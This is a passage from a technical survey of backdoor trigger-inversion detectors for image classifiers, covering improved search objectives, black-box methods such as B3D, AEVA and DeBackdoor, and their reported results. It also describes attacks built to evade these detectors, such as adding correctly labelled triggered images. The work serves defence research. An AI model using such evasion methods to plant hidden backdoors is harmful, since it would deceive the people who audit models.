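The poor result is less surprising given that TABOR itself reported an average F1 score of only 0.21 for Firefox logos on ImageNet. A picture of a strawberry or a clownfish is more like a logo than like a black square.

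## Later changes to the search objective

TABOR's penalties are based on how a planted trigger should look, for example that it should be compact and away from the main object. Later methods address more general problems with the search: the optimizer gets stuck, the space of possible patches is too large to explore in one attempt, and some patches imitate the target class instead of activating a backdoor. *BEAGLE* (2023) shows by example that a search may work against one attack but fail against another, so the results below apply only to the attacks tested.

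### Separate variables for raising and lowering each pixel

Neural Cleanse computes each altered pixel as $(1-m)x+m\Delta$, where $x$ is the original pixel, $m$ is the mask and $\Delta$ is the pattern's colour. A small change to $\Delta$ changes the altered pixel by $m$ times as much, and a small change to $m$ changes it by $\Delta-x$ times as much. The colour therefore has almost no effect on the loss when the mask is close to 0, and the mask has almost no effect when the colour is close to the image's. If both have to change to improve a pixel, the optimizer can leave it as it is even though a better patch exists.

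In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) argue that this multiplication traps the optimizer in local optima, where no small step improves the trigger. It also leaves many faint mask values. In a clean CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse's trigger for turning planes into dogs changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels, many of them by less than 10%, and worked on 66% of test images. The researchers could not simply delete the faint pixels, because the success rate fell quickly once only about 150 pixels were left.

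They removed the mask and gave each colour value two variables, $b^+$ for raising it and $b^-$ for lowering it:

$$x'=\text{clip}\left(x+\tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b^{+}+1\big)-\tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b^{-}+1\big)\right)$$

Here "clip" keeps the result within the valid range of colours. The loss is the usual cross-entropy plus a penalty that approximates the number of changed pixels:

$$\ell\big(y_t,f(x')\big)+\alpha\sum_{i,j}\left[\max_c\tfrac12\Big(\tanh\tfrac{b^{+}}{\gamma}+1\Big)+\max_c\tfrac12\Big(\tanh\tfrac{b^{-}}{\gamma}+1\Big)\right]$$

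The maximum is over the three colour channels, $\gamma$ is 10, and the search adjusts $\alpha$ according to the success rate. A strongly negative variable gives almost no change, and a strongly positive one gives the largest possible change. Because the tanh curve is nearly flat at both ends, an unchanged pixel tends to stay unchanged. With a single variable for both directions, zero change would lie on the steepest part of the curve, and the optimizer could hardly keep a pixel there. In a test on one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, a single variable changed all 1,024 pixels, compared with an average of 39 for two variables.

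Tao and colleagues compared the two searches on clean networks. Over all pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, triggers from the new search worked on 78% of unseen images on average, compared with 66% for Neural Cleanse. On eight pairs of ImageNet classes, Neural Cleanse's triggers changed more than 25,000 of about 50,000 pixels and worked on 42% of unseen images. Triggers from the new search changed between 432 and 822 pixels, worked on 62% of unseen images, and took less than 5 minutes each to find instead of about 9.

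Counting changed pixels favours the new method, because Neural Cleanse minimizes the sum of the mask values. A mask with 725 pixels at 5% opacity sums to about 36, slightly less than a mask with 39 opaque pixels. On a clean model for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the average trigger size was 55 for Neural Cleanse and 33 for the new search, each measured in its own unit. This gap is much smaller than the one on ImageNet.

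Smaller patches do not guarantee better detection, because a better optimizer also shrinks the patches for clean labels. Tao and colleagues put their search into K-Arm, the scanner by Shen and colleagues, and tested it on 100 models from each of three TrojAI rounds. Accuracy stayed at 85% in one round and rose from 91 to 92% and from 87 to 89% in the other two. The scans took 8 to 10% longer.

The new search made more difference against WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image instead of adding a patch. The table lists the anomaly indices for four backdoored models from the official WaNet release.

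| Dataset | Neural Cleanse search | Two-variable search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.51 | 3.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.74 | 2.25 |
| GTSRB | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| CelebA (faces) | 1.03 | 3.04 |

At a threshold of 2, the new search detects all four backdoored models, while Neural Cleanse detects none. Tao and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned low-level features such as curly lines, which a small patch can reproduce. The comparison includes no clean models, so it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate. The new search's indices for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB are also below the stricter thresholds that allow for the number of labels, which are 2.57 for CIFAR-10 and 3.04 for GTSRB.

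### Connected masks and several candidates

The search by Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, keeps the mask and pattern but does not choose a target label. Its loss is

$$L=f_{c^*}(x')+\lambda_1L_{\text{div}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{topo}}+R(m)$$

The first term is the model's output for the image's correct label $c^*$, and $R(m)$ penalizes the size and range of the mask. Minimizing the first term pushes the image out of its correct class without specifying a target class. This avoids a separate search for every label, which greatly reduces computation for a model with many labels. However, the image may end up in the nearest class instead of the attacker's target.

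To improve the odds, the method searches several times and rewards each new candidate for differing from the earlier ones:

$$L_{\text{div}}=-\sum_{j<i}\|m\odot\Delta-m_j\odot\Delta_j\|_2$$

Here $m_j$ and $\Delta_j$ are the mask and pattern from round $j$. A large, bright trigger is further from the earlier ones than a small, dark one is, so this term partly works against the penalty on size.

The topological term $L_{\text{topo}}$ favours masks that form a single connected piece. Imagine the mask as a landscape in which the height of each pixel is its mask value, and lower a water level from 1 to 0. An island appears at each peak, and two islands merge when the water falls to the level of the pass between them. Persistent homology, a technique for describing shapes, records the level at which each island appears (its birth) and the level at which it joins one with a higher peak (its death).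 The penalty is

$$L_{\text{topo}}=\sum_{p\neq p^*}\big(\text{birth}(p)-\text{death}(p)\big)^2$$

where $p^*$ is the island with the largest difference between the two levels. For example, a row of mask values 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 has three peaks. The peak at 0.6 merges with the one at 0.7 at level 0.5, and the peak at 0.7 merges with the one at 0.9 at level 0.2. The penalty is $0.1^2+0.5^2=0.26$. The optimizer can reduce it by lowering the smaller peaks or by filling in the gaps between them.

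Unlike TABOR's penalty on borders, the topological penalty does not favor compact shapes. A 4 × 4 square in the middle of an image has 16 borders and a line of 16 pixels has 34, but both are connected and have a topological penalty of 0. The penalty therefore suits triggers of unknown shape, but it does not help find a trigger that the attacker has deliberately scattered.

Because the search does not produce a patch for each label, Hu and colleagues cannot compare norms across labels. Instead, they describe the candidates by their geometry, colour, topology and effect on the network's neurons, and train a second network to classify models as clean or backdoored from these features. They report substantially better detection than earlier methods on their own synthetic models and on TrojAI models. Reese and colleagues, who call the method TopoTrigger, write that both the topological loss and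 the diversity loss contributed.

The drawback is that the defender needs labelled examples of clean and backdoored models. Hu and colleagues say a few are enough. But the examples have to resemble the model under test, as MNTD's poor results showed.

### Comparing the model with a repaired copy

A better optimizer can still find the wrong patch, because even clean networks have accidental weaknesses that one patch can exploit on many images. *Pick your Poison* argues that Neural Cleanse gets stuck on these weaknesses and misses backdoors, since an accidental trigger has similar properties to a planted one. In its remedy, calibrated trigger inversion, the defender copies the suspect model, tries to repair the copy, and searches for input changes that affect the original more than the copy. The repair should stop the planted trigger from working on the copy but leave the accidental weaknesses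 in place.

To repair the model, the defender freezes one copy and retrains another on trusted images, making its internal representation of them as different as possible from the frozen copy's while keeping its accuracy high. This takes 1% of the training data (500 images) for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for ImageNet. *Pick your Poison* reports that its defences mitigated every attack it tested and reduced accuracy by at most 2%.

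Detection now depends on what the repair removes. If the backdoor survives in the repaired copy, the planted trigger affects both models and the difference between them disappears. If the repair also removes some accidental weaknesses, those can look like planted triggers. Abad and colleagues found that a repair can disable the original trigger without removing the backdoor, so the first problem may be common.

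An attacker can influence whether the repair works by choosing how many training images to poison. *Pick your Poison* found that poisoning more images makes the backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect.

*Pick your Poison* also reports that both Neural Cleanse and the calibrated search detected backdoors in larger models but often could not reconstruct the exact trigger. In smaller models, Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor, but reconstructed the trigger accurately when it succeeded. In the tests by Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, all the missed backdoors were in deep networks. The two comparisons differ in more than network size, since *Pick your Poison* includes vision-language models such as OpenAI's CLIP, while Qiu and colleagues used only the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB datasets.

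### Separating ordinary features from backdoor features

A patch can also work because it contains features of the target class. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, check for this after the search. If a recovered trigger consists of features that naturally distinguish the target class from the victim class, their method does not treat it as evidence of a backdoor. The check removed 78 to 100% of false positives but increased false negatives by up to 30%, and Liu and colleagues report that overall accuracy rose by 17 to 41%.

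Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, separate the features before searching for a trigger. Their method, BTI-DBF, starts from ordinary features because the defender has clean images that contain them, but knows nothing about the backdoor. It splits the network into $h$, the layers that turn an image into features, and $g$, the layers that turn features into a label. It then fits a mask $u$ with one value between 0 and 1 for each feature:

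$$\min_u\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(y,g(h(x)\odot u)\big)-\ell\big(y,g(h(x)\odot(1-u))\big)\Big]$$

The first term of the objective favors masks that keep the features the network needs to classify clean images correctly. The second favors masks for which the network misclassifies those images when it has only the rejected features. A backdoor is then likely to be in the rejected features.

In the second step, BTI-DBF trains a generator $G$, a network that turns a clean image into a version with a trigger:

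$$\min_G\sum_x\Big[\big\|(h(x)-h(G(x)))\odot u\big\|-\big\|(h(x)-h(G(x)))\odot(1-u)\big\|\Big]$$

The generator is trained to keep the ordinary features the same and change the remaining ones as much as possible, while changing each image by no more than a fixed amount $\tau$. Because the generator can alter each image differently, the method can also imitate triggers that are not fixed patches. The method runs once per model, regardless of the number of labels.

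Xu and colleagues designed BTI-DBF to remove backdoors rather than detect them. They use the generated images to retrain the model with correct labels, or to train a second generator that cleans suspicious inputs. The first generator produces changed images whether or not the model has a backdoor, so anyone using it for detection has to add a decision rule.

### Penalizing the target class's own features

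*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) adds a penalty to existing scanners that suppresses each label's ordinary features during the search. For a backdoor target, both the trigger and the class's ordinary features affect scores such as trigger size, whereas for a clean label only the ordinary features do. Strong ordinary features can make a clean label look suspicious or hide the target among several classes that are easy to reach. With class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), the score mainly reflects the trigger's contribution.

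The motivating case is a linear classifier, which gives each label $k$ a score $w_k^\top x$ for a feature vector $x$. A scanner that searches for the highest-scoring vector of length 1 finds the one in the direction of $w_k$, whose score is $\|w_k\|$. In some linear classifiers, training makes $w_k$ a weighted sum of the training examples of its class, so for a clean label, $w_k$ lies entirely within the space those examples span. If the scanner may use only vectors orthogonal to that space, the highest possible score for a clean label is 0. The target label's weights also include poisoned examples, and the part of these that lies outside the space spanned by the clean examples can still produce a positive score.

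For example, let the first feature belong to clean class A, the second to target class T and the third to the trigger, with $w_A=(5,0,0)$ and $w_T=(0,3,2)$. Without the restriction, A scores 5 and T scores $\sqrt{13}$, or about 3.6, so the clean class looks more suspicious. The restriction removes the first feature from A's score, which falls to 0, and the second feature from T's score, which falls to 2.

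The argument does not carry over exactly to a real network. If a class has more training examples than there are features, the examples can span the entire feature space and leave no direction at right angles to them. Yang and colleagues therefore use a penalty instead of a strict rule. They fit a feature mask $v_t$ for each label in the same way as BTI-DBF, but using only clean images of that class, $D_t$. The penalty measures how closely the features of an altered image $x'$ align with the ordinary features of the label:

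$$C_t(x')=\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{z\in D_t}\max\Big(0,\ \cos\big(h(x'),\,v_t\odot h(z)\big)\Big)$$

The cosine is 1 if two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The maximum removes negative values, so features that point away from the class do not improve the search objective. Without it, detection of one BadNets attack fell from 96% to 70%. Using a single mask for all classes reduced detection to 88%.

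With the penalty, the Neural Cleanse objective becomes

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_x\Big[\ell\big(y_t,f(x')\big)+\lambda_C\,C_t(x')\Big]+\lambda|m|$$

with $\lambda_C=0.01$. A patch for a clean label can no longer work cheaply by imitating the class, so it should have to grow. The patch for a backdoored label can still use the trigger's features. The scanner then compares mask norms as before.

### Results for four detectors

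Yang and colleagues added the penalty to Neural Cleanse and two other existing detectors, PT-RED and MMBD. PT-RED searches for a faint additive pattern for each pair of classes. For each label, MMBD searches for any input that maximizes the gap between that label's score and the next highest, and treats an unusually large gap as a sign of a backdoor. Yang and colleagues compared the results with BTI-DBF.

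For each dataset, the researchers trained ten clean models and ten models per attack, and scanned every model five times from different random starts. TinyImageNet here is a 40-class subset of small ImageNet photographs. A detection counted only if the scanner also identified the correct target label. The table gives averages calculated from the published results, covering 19 attack settings on CIFAR-10, 16 on GTSRB and 15 on TinyImageNet.

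| Detector | CIFAR-10: detected | CIFAR-10: clean flagged | GTSRB: detected | GTSRB: clean flagged | TinyImageNet: detected | TinyImageNet: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 48% | 28% | 57% | 38% | 61% | 90% |
| Neural Cleanse with CSO | 63% | 30% | 69% | 26% | 69% | 72% |
| PT-RED | 51% | 38% | 46% | 58% | 50% | 0% |
| PT-RED with CSO | 60% | 28% | 59% | 34% | 65% | 0% |
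| MMBD | 46% | 14% | 55% | 24% | 56% | 22% |
| MMBD with CSO | 76% | 4% | 81% | 14% | 78% | 12% |
| BTI-DBF | 63% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 54% | 32% |

The penalty raised the average detection rate by 9 to 15 percentage points for Neural Cleanse and PT-RED, and by 22 to 30 for MMBD. It lowered the rate in only 8 of the 150 combinations of detector and attack, and never by more than 6 points. MMBD probably gained the most because its original version uses no clean images, so the penalty added information that the other two already used.

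A version of MMBD that maximizes the label's own score instead of the gap to the next label also worked with the penalty, but less well. On the eight CIFAR-10 attacks in which the trigger affects every class, its detection rate averaged 79%, compared with 85% for MMBD with CSO.

The results for BTI-DBF provide little evidence about its value for repairing models. Yang and colleagues had to add the decision rule, which flags a model if the most common predicted class accounts for more than $1/K$ of the generated images, where $K$ is the number of labels. The most common class always accounts for at least $1/K$ of the images, so this rule should flag almost every model. It did so on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but the rule as described does not explain why 68% of the runs on clean TinyImageNet models passed. With the strictest threshold, which requires the model to assign all the images to one class,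 BTI-DBF still flagged 60% of the clean runs on CIFAR-10 and all of those on GTSRB.

Detection rates are low partly because the researchers poisoned as few training images as possible while keeping the attacks effective. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, they poisoned 50 images (0.1%), a far smaller share than Wang and colleagues had used. BTI-DBF had detected every BadNets model in earlier tests with 5% poisoning, but detected only 72% in these tests. When the researchers raised the share to 10% for four attacks that are hard to detect, MMBD with CSO detected 88 to 100% of the backdoored models.

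Even at the low rate, Neural Cleanse did well on the attacks Wang and colleagues designed it for. It detected 90% of CIFAR-10 models and all TinyImageNet models with a BadNets patch that worked on every class. It did much worse on triggers that are not fixed patches. On CIFAR-10, it detected 26% of models backdoored with WaNet and none with BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours in an image. CSO raised these rates to 54% and 18%. False alarms are a more serious problem. On TinyImageNet, Neural Cleanse flagged clean models in 90% of runs, and in 72% with CSO, so a positive result there is almost no evidence of a backdoor.

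The repeated scans also provide evidence on the effect of random starts, which the 2019 evaluation lacked. Neural Cleanse passed clean CIFAR-10 models in 36 of 50 runs, with five runs per model. If each model had received the same verdict in all five runs, the number of passes would be a multiple of five, so at least one model must have passed in some runs and failed in others. Each percentage for a single attack is still based on only ten networks, because repeating the scans does not add models to the sample.

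### Attacks that mix ordinary and backdoor features

Yang and colleagues also devised an attack that is harder to detect. The trigger of a source-specific backdoor normally also works on many images from classes the attacker did not choose. To reduce this, they put the trigger on some images from those classes but kept their correct labels, which taught the network to ignore the trigger there.

A test of this on CIFAR-10 used a BadNets patch meant for one source class. Adding as many correctly labelled triggered images as mislabelled ones reduced the trigger's success on unintended classes from 54% to 25%. Detection by Neural Cleanse fell from 94% to 48% without CSO and from 90% to 66% with it. Detection by MMBD with CSO fell from 96% to 70%, and to 46% when the attacker added three times as many correctly labelled images.

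CSO assumes that a trigger's features differ from the ordinary features of the target class. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 by measuring the average cosine similarity between the deep-layer features of images from other classes and those of images from the target class.

| Attack | Without trigger | With trigger | Between target-class images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
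| WaNet | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Input-aware trigger | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| BppAttack | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The patch and the warping hardly increase the resemblance to the target class, which supports the assumption. BppAttack and the input-aware attack, which computes a different trigger for each image, more than double it. Both seem to work partly by making an image look like the target class inside the network, which is what CSO penalizes. BppAttack was also the hardest of the attacks on all classes for MMBD with CSO to detect on CIFAR-10, with a detection rate of 36%. Other factors also make detection difficult, because the rate for WaNet limited to one source class was 20%.

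Yang and colleagues then tried to defeat their own method by blending pieces of a dog's face into other images as the trigger for the class "dog", at strengths from 0.2 to 0.8. At the highest strength, the cosine was 0.64, close to the 0.67 between real dog images, but MMBD with CSO still detected the backdoor in 90% of trials. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one target class, and the trigger becomes easy to see at high strengths. On an older attack that trains the network to make its internal representations of clean and poisoned images indistinguishable, MMBD found 40% of backdoors with CSO and none without it.

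The penalty needs few clean images. MMBD with CSO performed almost as well with 5 images per class as with 10, and mislabelling 30% of the images reduced detection of the BadNets attack only from 96% to 90%. With one image per class, the method flagged 30% of clean models as backdoored. The researchers took these images from the training set, which a buyer of the model may not have. *CSO-LLM* (2026) extends the approach to language models, where the search builds a trigger one token at a time.

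### What the later methods keep from Neural Cleanse

| Method | Keeps | Changes or drops |
|---|---|---|
| Two-variable search | A search for each label and the MAD score | Replaces the mask and pattern with two variables per colour value |
| Topological search | The mask and pattern | Drops the search for each label and replaces the MAD score with a trained classifier |
| Calibrated inversion | An anomaly score for each label | Adds a repaired copy of the model for comparison |
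| BTI-DBF | A mask, but over internal features | Drops the search for each label and the MAD score |
| Neural Cleanse with CSO | The pixel mask, the search for each label and the MAD score | Adds a feature mask for each label and a penalty on ordinary features |

Dropping the search for each label saves time, but it also means that labels can no longer be compared with one another. The topological search needs example models in place of that comparison, and BTI-DBF produced many false alarms when Yang and colleagues used it with a simple threshold. CSO keeps the comparison and makes it more informative, but it still has the limits of the MAD score, including its failure on two-class models.

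## Recovering triggers with query access only

Every search described so far calculates gradients, which requires the model's weights. A hospital or bank that uses a classifier through a vendor's online service has only black-box access. It can measure how well a patch works, but the classifier's outputs don't show which pixels to change to improve it.

### What the defender loses without gradients

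With the weights, one backward pass through the network gives the effect of every mask and pattern value. Without them, the defender could estimate these effects by changing one value at a time, but this is too slow even for small images. The mask and pattern for a GTSRB image have 4,096 values in total, so 1,000 updates with batches of 32 images would need about 131 million queries for one label.

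If the service returns a probability for every label, the defender can detect small improvements to a patch. For example, raising the target label's probability from 0.1% to 0.2% lowers the cross-entropy by 0.69. If the service returns only the most probable label, the defender can't detect this change. Most changes to a poor patch then yield no information, because the defender sees no improvement until the service classifies an image as the target label.

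*Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) and *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) need the service to return probabilities. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) needs only the top label. DeepInspect, an earlier scanner, was also presented as black-box but uses the model's gradients.

### B3D: estimating gradients from random patches

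B3D, the method of Dong and colleagues, keeps the Neural Cleanse loss, $F(m,\Delta)$, but treats the mask and pattern as random. Instead of adjusting one patch, it adjusts the distribution from which it draws patches:

$$m_i\sim\text{Bernoulli}\big(g(\theta_{m,i})\big),\qquad \Delta=g(\theta_\Delta+\sigma\varepsilon),\qquad g(v)=\tfrac12(\tanh v+1)$$

Each pixel $i$ is in the mask with probability $g(\theta_{m,i})$ and outside it otherwise, so a sampled mask contains only zeros and ones. The pattern's colours vary around a central value, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\sigma$ is 0.1. One update works as follows:

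1. Draw $k=50$ masks, and evaluate the loss for each with the pattern at its central value.
2. Estimate the gradient for the mask variables:

$$\hat\nabla_{\theta_m}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}F\big(m_j,g(\theta_\Delta)\big)\cdot2\big(m_j-g(\theta_m)\big)$$

3. Draw 50 noise patterns, and evaluate the loss for each with the mask at its current probabilities.
4. Estimate the gradient for the pattern variables:

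$$\hat\nabla_{\theta_\Delta}=\frac1{k\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{k}F\big(g(\theta_m),g(\theta_\Delta+\sigma\varepsilon_j)\big)\,\varepsilon_j$$

5. Pass both estimates to Adam, which changes the variables so as to lower the loss.

The factor $2(m_j-g(\theta_m))$ is positive for pixels in the sampled mask and negative for the others. If the loss tends to be low when a pixel is in the mask, the sum for that pixel is negative, and Adam raises its probability.

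The earlier four-pixel example can illustrate one estimate. The backdoor for label A depends only on the fourth pixel, the pattern is white, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Suppose every pixel has a 50% chance of being in the mask and B3D draws only four masks.

| Sampled mask | Cross-entropy | Size penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.007 | 0.2 | 0.207 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 5.007 | 0.1 | 5.107 |
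| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0.007 | 0.3 | 0.307 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 5.007 | 0.1 | 5.107 |

At a probability of 0.5, the factor is +1 for a pixel in the mask and −1 for a pixel outside it. The estimate for the fourth pixel is therefore

$$\frac{0.207-5.107+0.307-5.107}{4}=-2.43$$

The fourth pixel's exact value is −2.45, close to its estimate of −2.43. The first pixel was in the same two masks, so it gets the same estimate, although its exact value is +0.05. With 50 masks, such overlaps distort the estimates much less, and the typical error for an irrelevant pixel in this example is about 0.5. That is small enough to identify the fourth pixel but ten times larger than the effect of the size penalty, so B3D can remove surplus pixels only by averaging over many updates. Dong and colleagues report similar results for any $k$ between 20 and 100.

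### B3D compared with Neural Cleanse and TABOR

Dong and colleagues tested 572 ResNet-18 models, about a quarter of them clean. The triggers ranged from 1 × 1 to 3 × 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and were 15 × 15 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The gradient-based methods and B3D used the full test sets as clean samples: 10,000 images for CIFAR-10, 12,630 for GTSRB and 500 for ImageNet. The last column shows a version of B3D that uses synthetic images instead.

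| Result | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | B3D | B3D, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: clean models flagged, of 50 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10: backdoored models missed, of 150 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| GTSRB: clean models flagged, of 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GTSRB: backdoored models missed, of 129 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet: clean models flagged, of 50 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ImageNet: backdoored models missed, of 150 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 8 |

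Working without gradients made almost no difference to detection, but these backdoors should be easy to find because every trigger covered less than 1% of the image. Although the detection results on GTSRB were perfect, B3D flagged at least one clean label alongside the target in 58 of the 129 backdoored models, and Neural Cleanse did so in 49.

All four methods used a modified outlier test. Dong and colleagues found that the MAD worked poorly with few classes, so they also flagged any label whose norm was below a quarter of the median. This rule can detect a tiny trigger even when the clean norms vary so much that no anomaly index can reach 2. With two classes, it flags the label with the smaller norm if that norm is less than a seventh of the larger one.

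The researchers attribute Neural Cleanse's eight false alarms on CIFAR-10 to its continuous masks. In one clean model, the mask for one label covered a large area with faint values that added up to only 20.5, while the norms for the other labels were between 30.1 and 44.8. B3D samples masks of zeros and ones, so it is less likely to produce a small norm this way. The explanation is plausible, but B3D's advantage disappeared when they repeated the test with VGG-16 networks, where each method flagged one of 50 clean models.

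The paper's accuracy figures have a weakness because they count a backdoored model as a success even when the method flags only wrong labels. In the same VGG-16 test, B3D's 97.0% accuracy includes four such models, and Neural Cleanse's 98.5% includes three.

### Synthetic images and filtering with B3D

When the defender has no clean images, B3D can create substitutes using only queries. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes each image to raise the probability of an assigned class, using the same kind of gradient estimate. Dong and colleagues made 100 images per class. The classes have to be balanced because if the model already assigned most of the images to one label, a very small patch would be enough to produce that label even without a backdoor.

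Noise worked for the small images of CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but not for ImageNet, where the researchers used images generated by another network, BigGAN. A defender with a large-image classifier would therefore need a suitable generator. The synthetic version also returned larger triggers in some cases. For single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10, the recovered triggers had an average norm of 3.7, compared with 0.8 when B3D used real images.

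A customer of an online service cannot retrain the model, so the paper proposes filtering the model's inputs. The filter adds the recovered trigger to each incoming image and compares the model's probabilities before and after. A small change suggests that the image already carried a trigger. With B3D's triggers, the filter separated clean from triggered images with an AUC of 0.996 on CIFAR-10, 0.995 on GTSRB and 0.981 on ImageNet. Genuine images of the target class are the most likely to be rejected by mistake, since adding the trigger should not change their label either.

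### AEVA: looking for peaks with only the top label

AEVA has to estimate a gradient from answers that usually do not change. It therefore starts at a point where they do. To test a label $t$, it takes an image $x$ from another class and an image $x_t$ that the model assigns to $t$, and mixes them:

$$x\leftarrow(1-\alpha)x+\alpha x_t$$

A binary search finds the $\alpha$ at which the model's answer switches. Near this boundary, a little noise can push the image to either side. AEVA adds $N=200$ faint random patterns $u_j$, one at a time, and records $S_j=1$ if the model returns $t$ and $S_j=-1$ if it does not. The estimated direction towards $t$ is

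$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}(S_j-\bar S)\,u_j$$

where $\bar S$ is the average of the recorded values. AEVA uses such estimates to find, for each image, a small additive change $\mu$ that makes the model return $t$, with a penalty on its L1 norm. It does not look for one patch that works on all images, so its result is a map of sensitive pixels and not a trigger that the defender could use for repair.

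Guo, Li and Liu expected this map to peak sharply at the trigger's position if the label is infected, because a few pixels there have an unusually strong effect. They proved that in a linear classifier, the share of the change outside the trigger's area approaches zero as the number of poisoned training examples grows. They also proved a similar result for kernel regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples. Neither proof covers an ordinary deep network, or training data that is only 10% poisoned, so the evidence for AEVA comes from experiments.

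The steps from these maps to a verdict are:

1. Divide the absolute values in each map by their sum, so that maps of different strength are comparable.
2. Take the largest value in each map, called the adversarial peak.
3. For each source class, keep the highest peak among its images.
4. Add these highest peaks over all source classes to get a score $R_t$ for the label.
5. Calculate the anomaly index of each label's score using the MAD, and flag labels with unusually large scores.

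For example, if the median score is 0.30 and the scaled MAD is 0.04, a label with a score of 0.50 has an index of 5. This is above the threshold of 4, which the researchers chose using separate models known to be clean or backdoored. A customer with access to only one model could not repeat this calibration.

The maximum in step 3 is necessary because individual images are unreliable. In a ResNet-44 with a 4 × 4 trigger, 47% of the peaks for the infected label fell within the range for clean labels. If peaks from different images were independent, the chance of six all falling within that range would be $0.47^6$, or about 1%. Peaks from the same model are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real chance is probably higher.

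Guo, Li and Liu tested 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for each of three datasets, with five network designs and four attacks. The attacks used opaque 4 × 4 squares, squares at 10% opacity and two kinds of less visible trigger. AEVA used 40 clean images per class, or 400 for CIFAR-10 and 8,000 for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table gives average accuracy over the four attacks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues presented DL-TND, a white-box scanner for defenders with little data, in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*.

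| Dataset | AEVA | Neural Cleanse | DL-TND |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 95.2% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.0% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 98.0% | 94.8% | 99.3% |

AEVA's result on a backdoored model counted as correct only if it flagged the infected label and no other, a stricter rule than the one for B3D. These results are impressive for a method that gets only labels from the model, although a good white-box scanner still made far fewer errors.

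AEVA works less well when anything spreads out the peak. With two triggers for one label, its accuracy on backdoored TinyImageNet models was 81.7%, and with three it was 48.3%. Summing the five largest values in each map instead of using only the largest raised these figures to 93.3% and 88.3%. AEVA also failed on triggers of 14 × 14 pixels or more on TinyImageNet, and the MAD test failed once three of the ten CIFAR-10 labels were infected.

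AEVA does not cover triggers that are faint patterns over the whole image. Guo, Li and Liu argue that such backdoors make a model fragile in a way that simpler tests can detect. In CIFAR-10 models with a full-image trigger at 10% opacity, slight random noise changed the predicted label of 67.8% of clean images, compared with 0.2% for a normally trained model. Testing with noise could be a simple extra check, but they tried it on only one network design.

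### DeBackdoor: searching within a template

Popovic and colleagues reduce the problem by first stating what kind of trigger to look for. Each template has its own variables:

- For a patch, the search varies its position, size, shape and colours.
- For a blended trigger, it varies a faint pattern over the whole image.
- For WaNet, which warps the image, it varies a grid of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 control points with two numbers each, or 18 to 72 numbers in total.

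The search aims for a high attack success rate. With 32 images, this rate can change only in steps of about 3%, so most small improvements would go unnoticed. DeBackdoor replaces it with a continuous version:

$$\text{cASR}=\frac1b\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa\,\delta(x)}}$$

Here $b$ is the number of images, and $\delta(x)$ is the target label's score minus the highest score of any other label. A very large $\kappa$ gives the ordinary success rate. At $\kappa=0.6$, the value the researchers preferred, a patch that changes an image's $\delta$ from −5 to −2 raises that image's contribution from 0.05 to 0.23, even though the model's predicted label stays the same.

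The paper defines $\delta$ as a difference of probabilities, which is inconsistent with its published results. Such a difference lies between −1 and 1, so with $\kappa=0.6$ the cASR could never exceed 0.65, yet many backdoored models scored above 0.99. The calculation probably uses the logits, which the network converts to probabilities. A defender can recover differences between logits by subtracting log probabilities, so the method needs no additional access.

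DeBackdoor searches by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate so that it does not get stuck:

1. Start with a random trigger from the template.
2. Make a small random change, such as moving the patch or altering a pixel.
3. If the new trigger has a higher cASR, keep it.
4. If not, keep it with a probability $p$ that falls during the search. Otherwise, return to the previous trigger.
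5. Repeat for $s$ steps, usually 10,000.

A temperature $T$ controls how readily the search accepts a worse trigger at step $k$:

$$T=\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{k+\epsilon}-\frac{1}{s+\epsilon}\right)$$

In the standard form of simulated annealing, $p=e^{\Delta C/T}$, where $\Delta C$ is the (negative) change in the objective. If $\epsilon$ were 100, a trigger whose cASR was 0.05 lower than the current trigger's would have a 90% chance of being accepted at step 100 and a 0.6% chance at step 5,000. Popovic and colleagues emphasize that simulated annealing provably finds the best solution given enough steps, but the proof does not show that 10,000 are enough.

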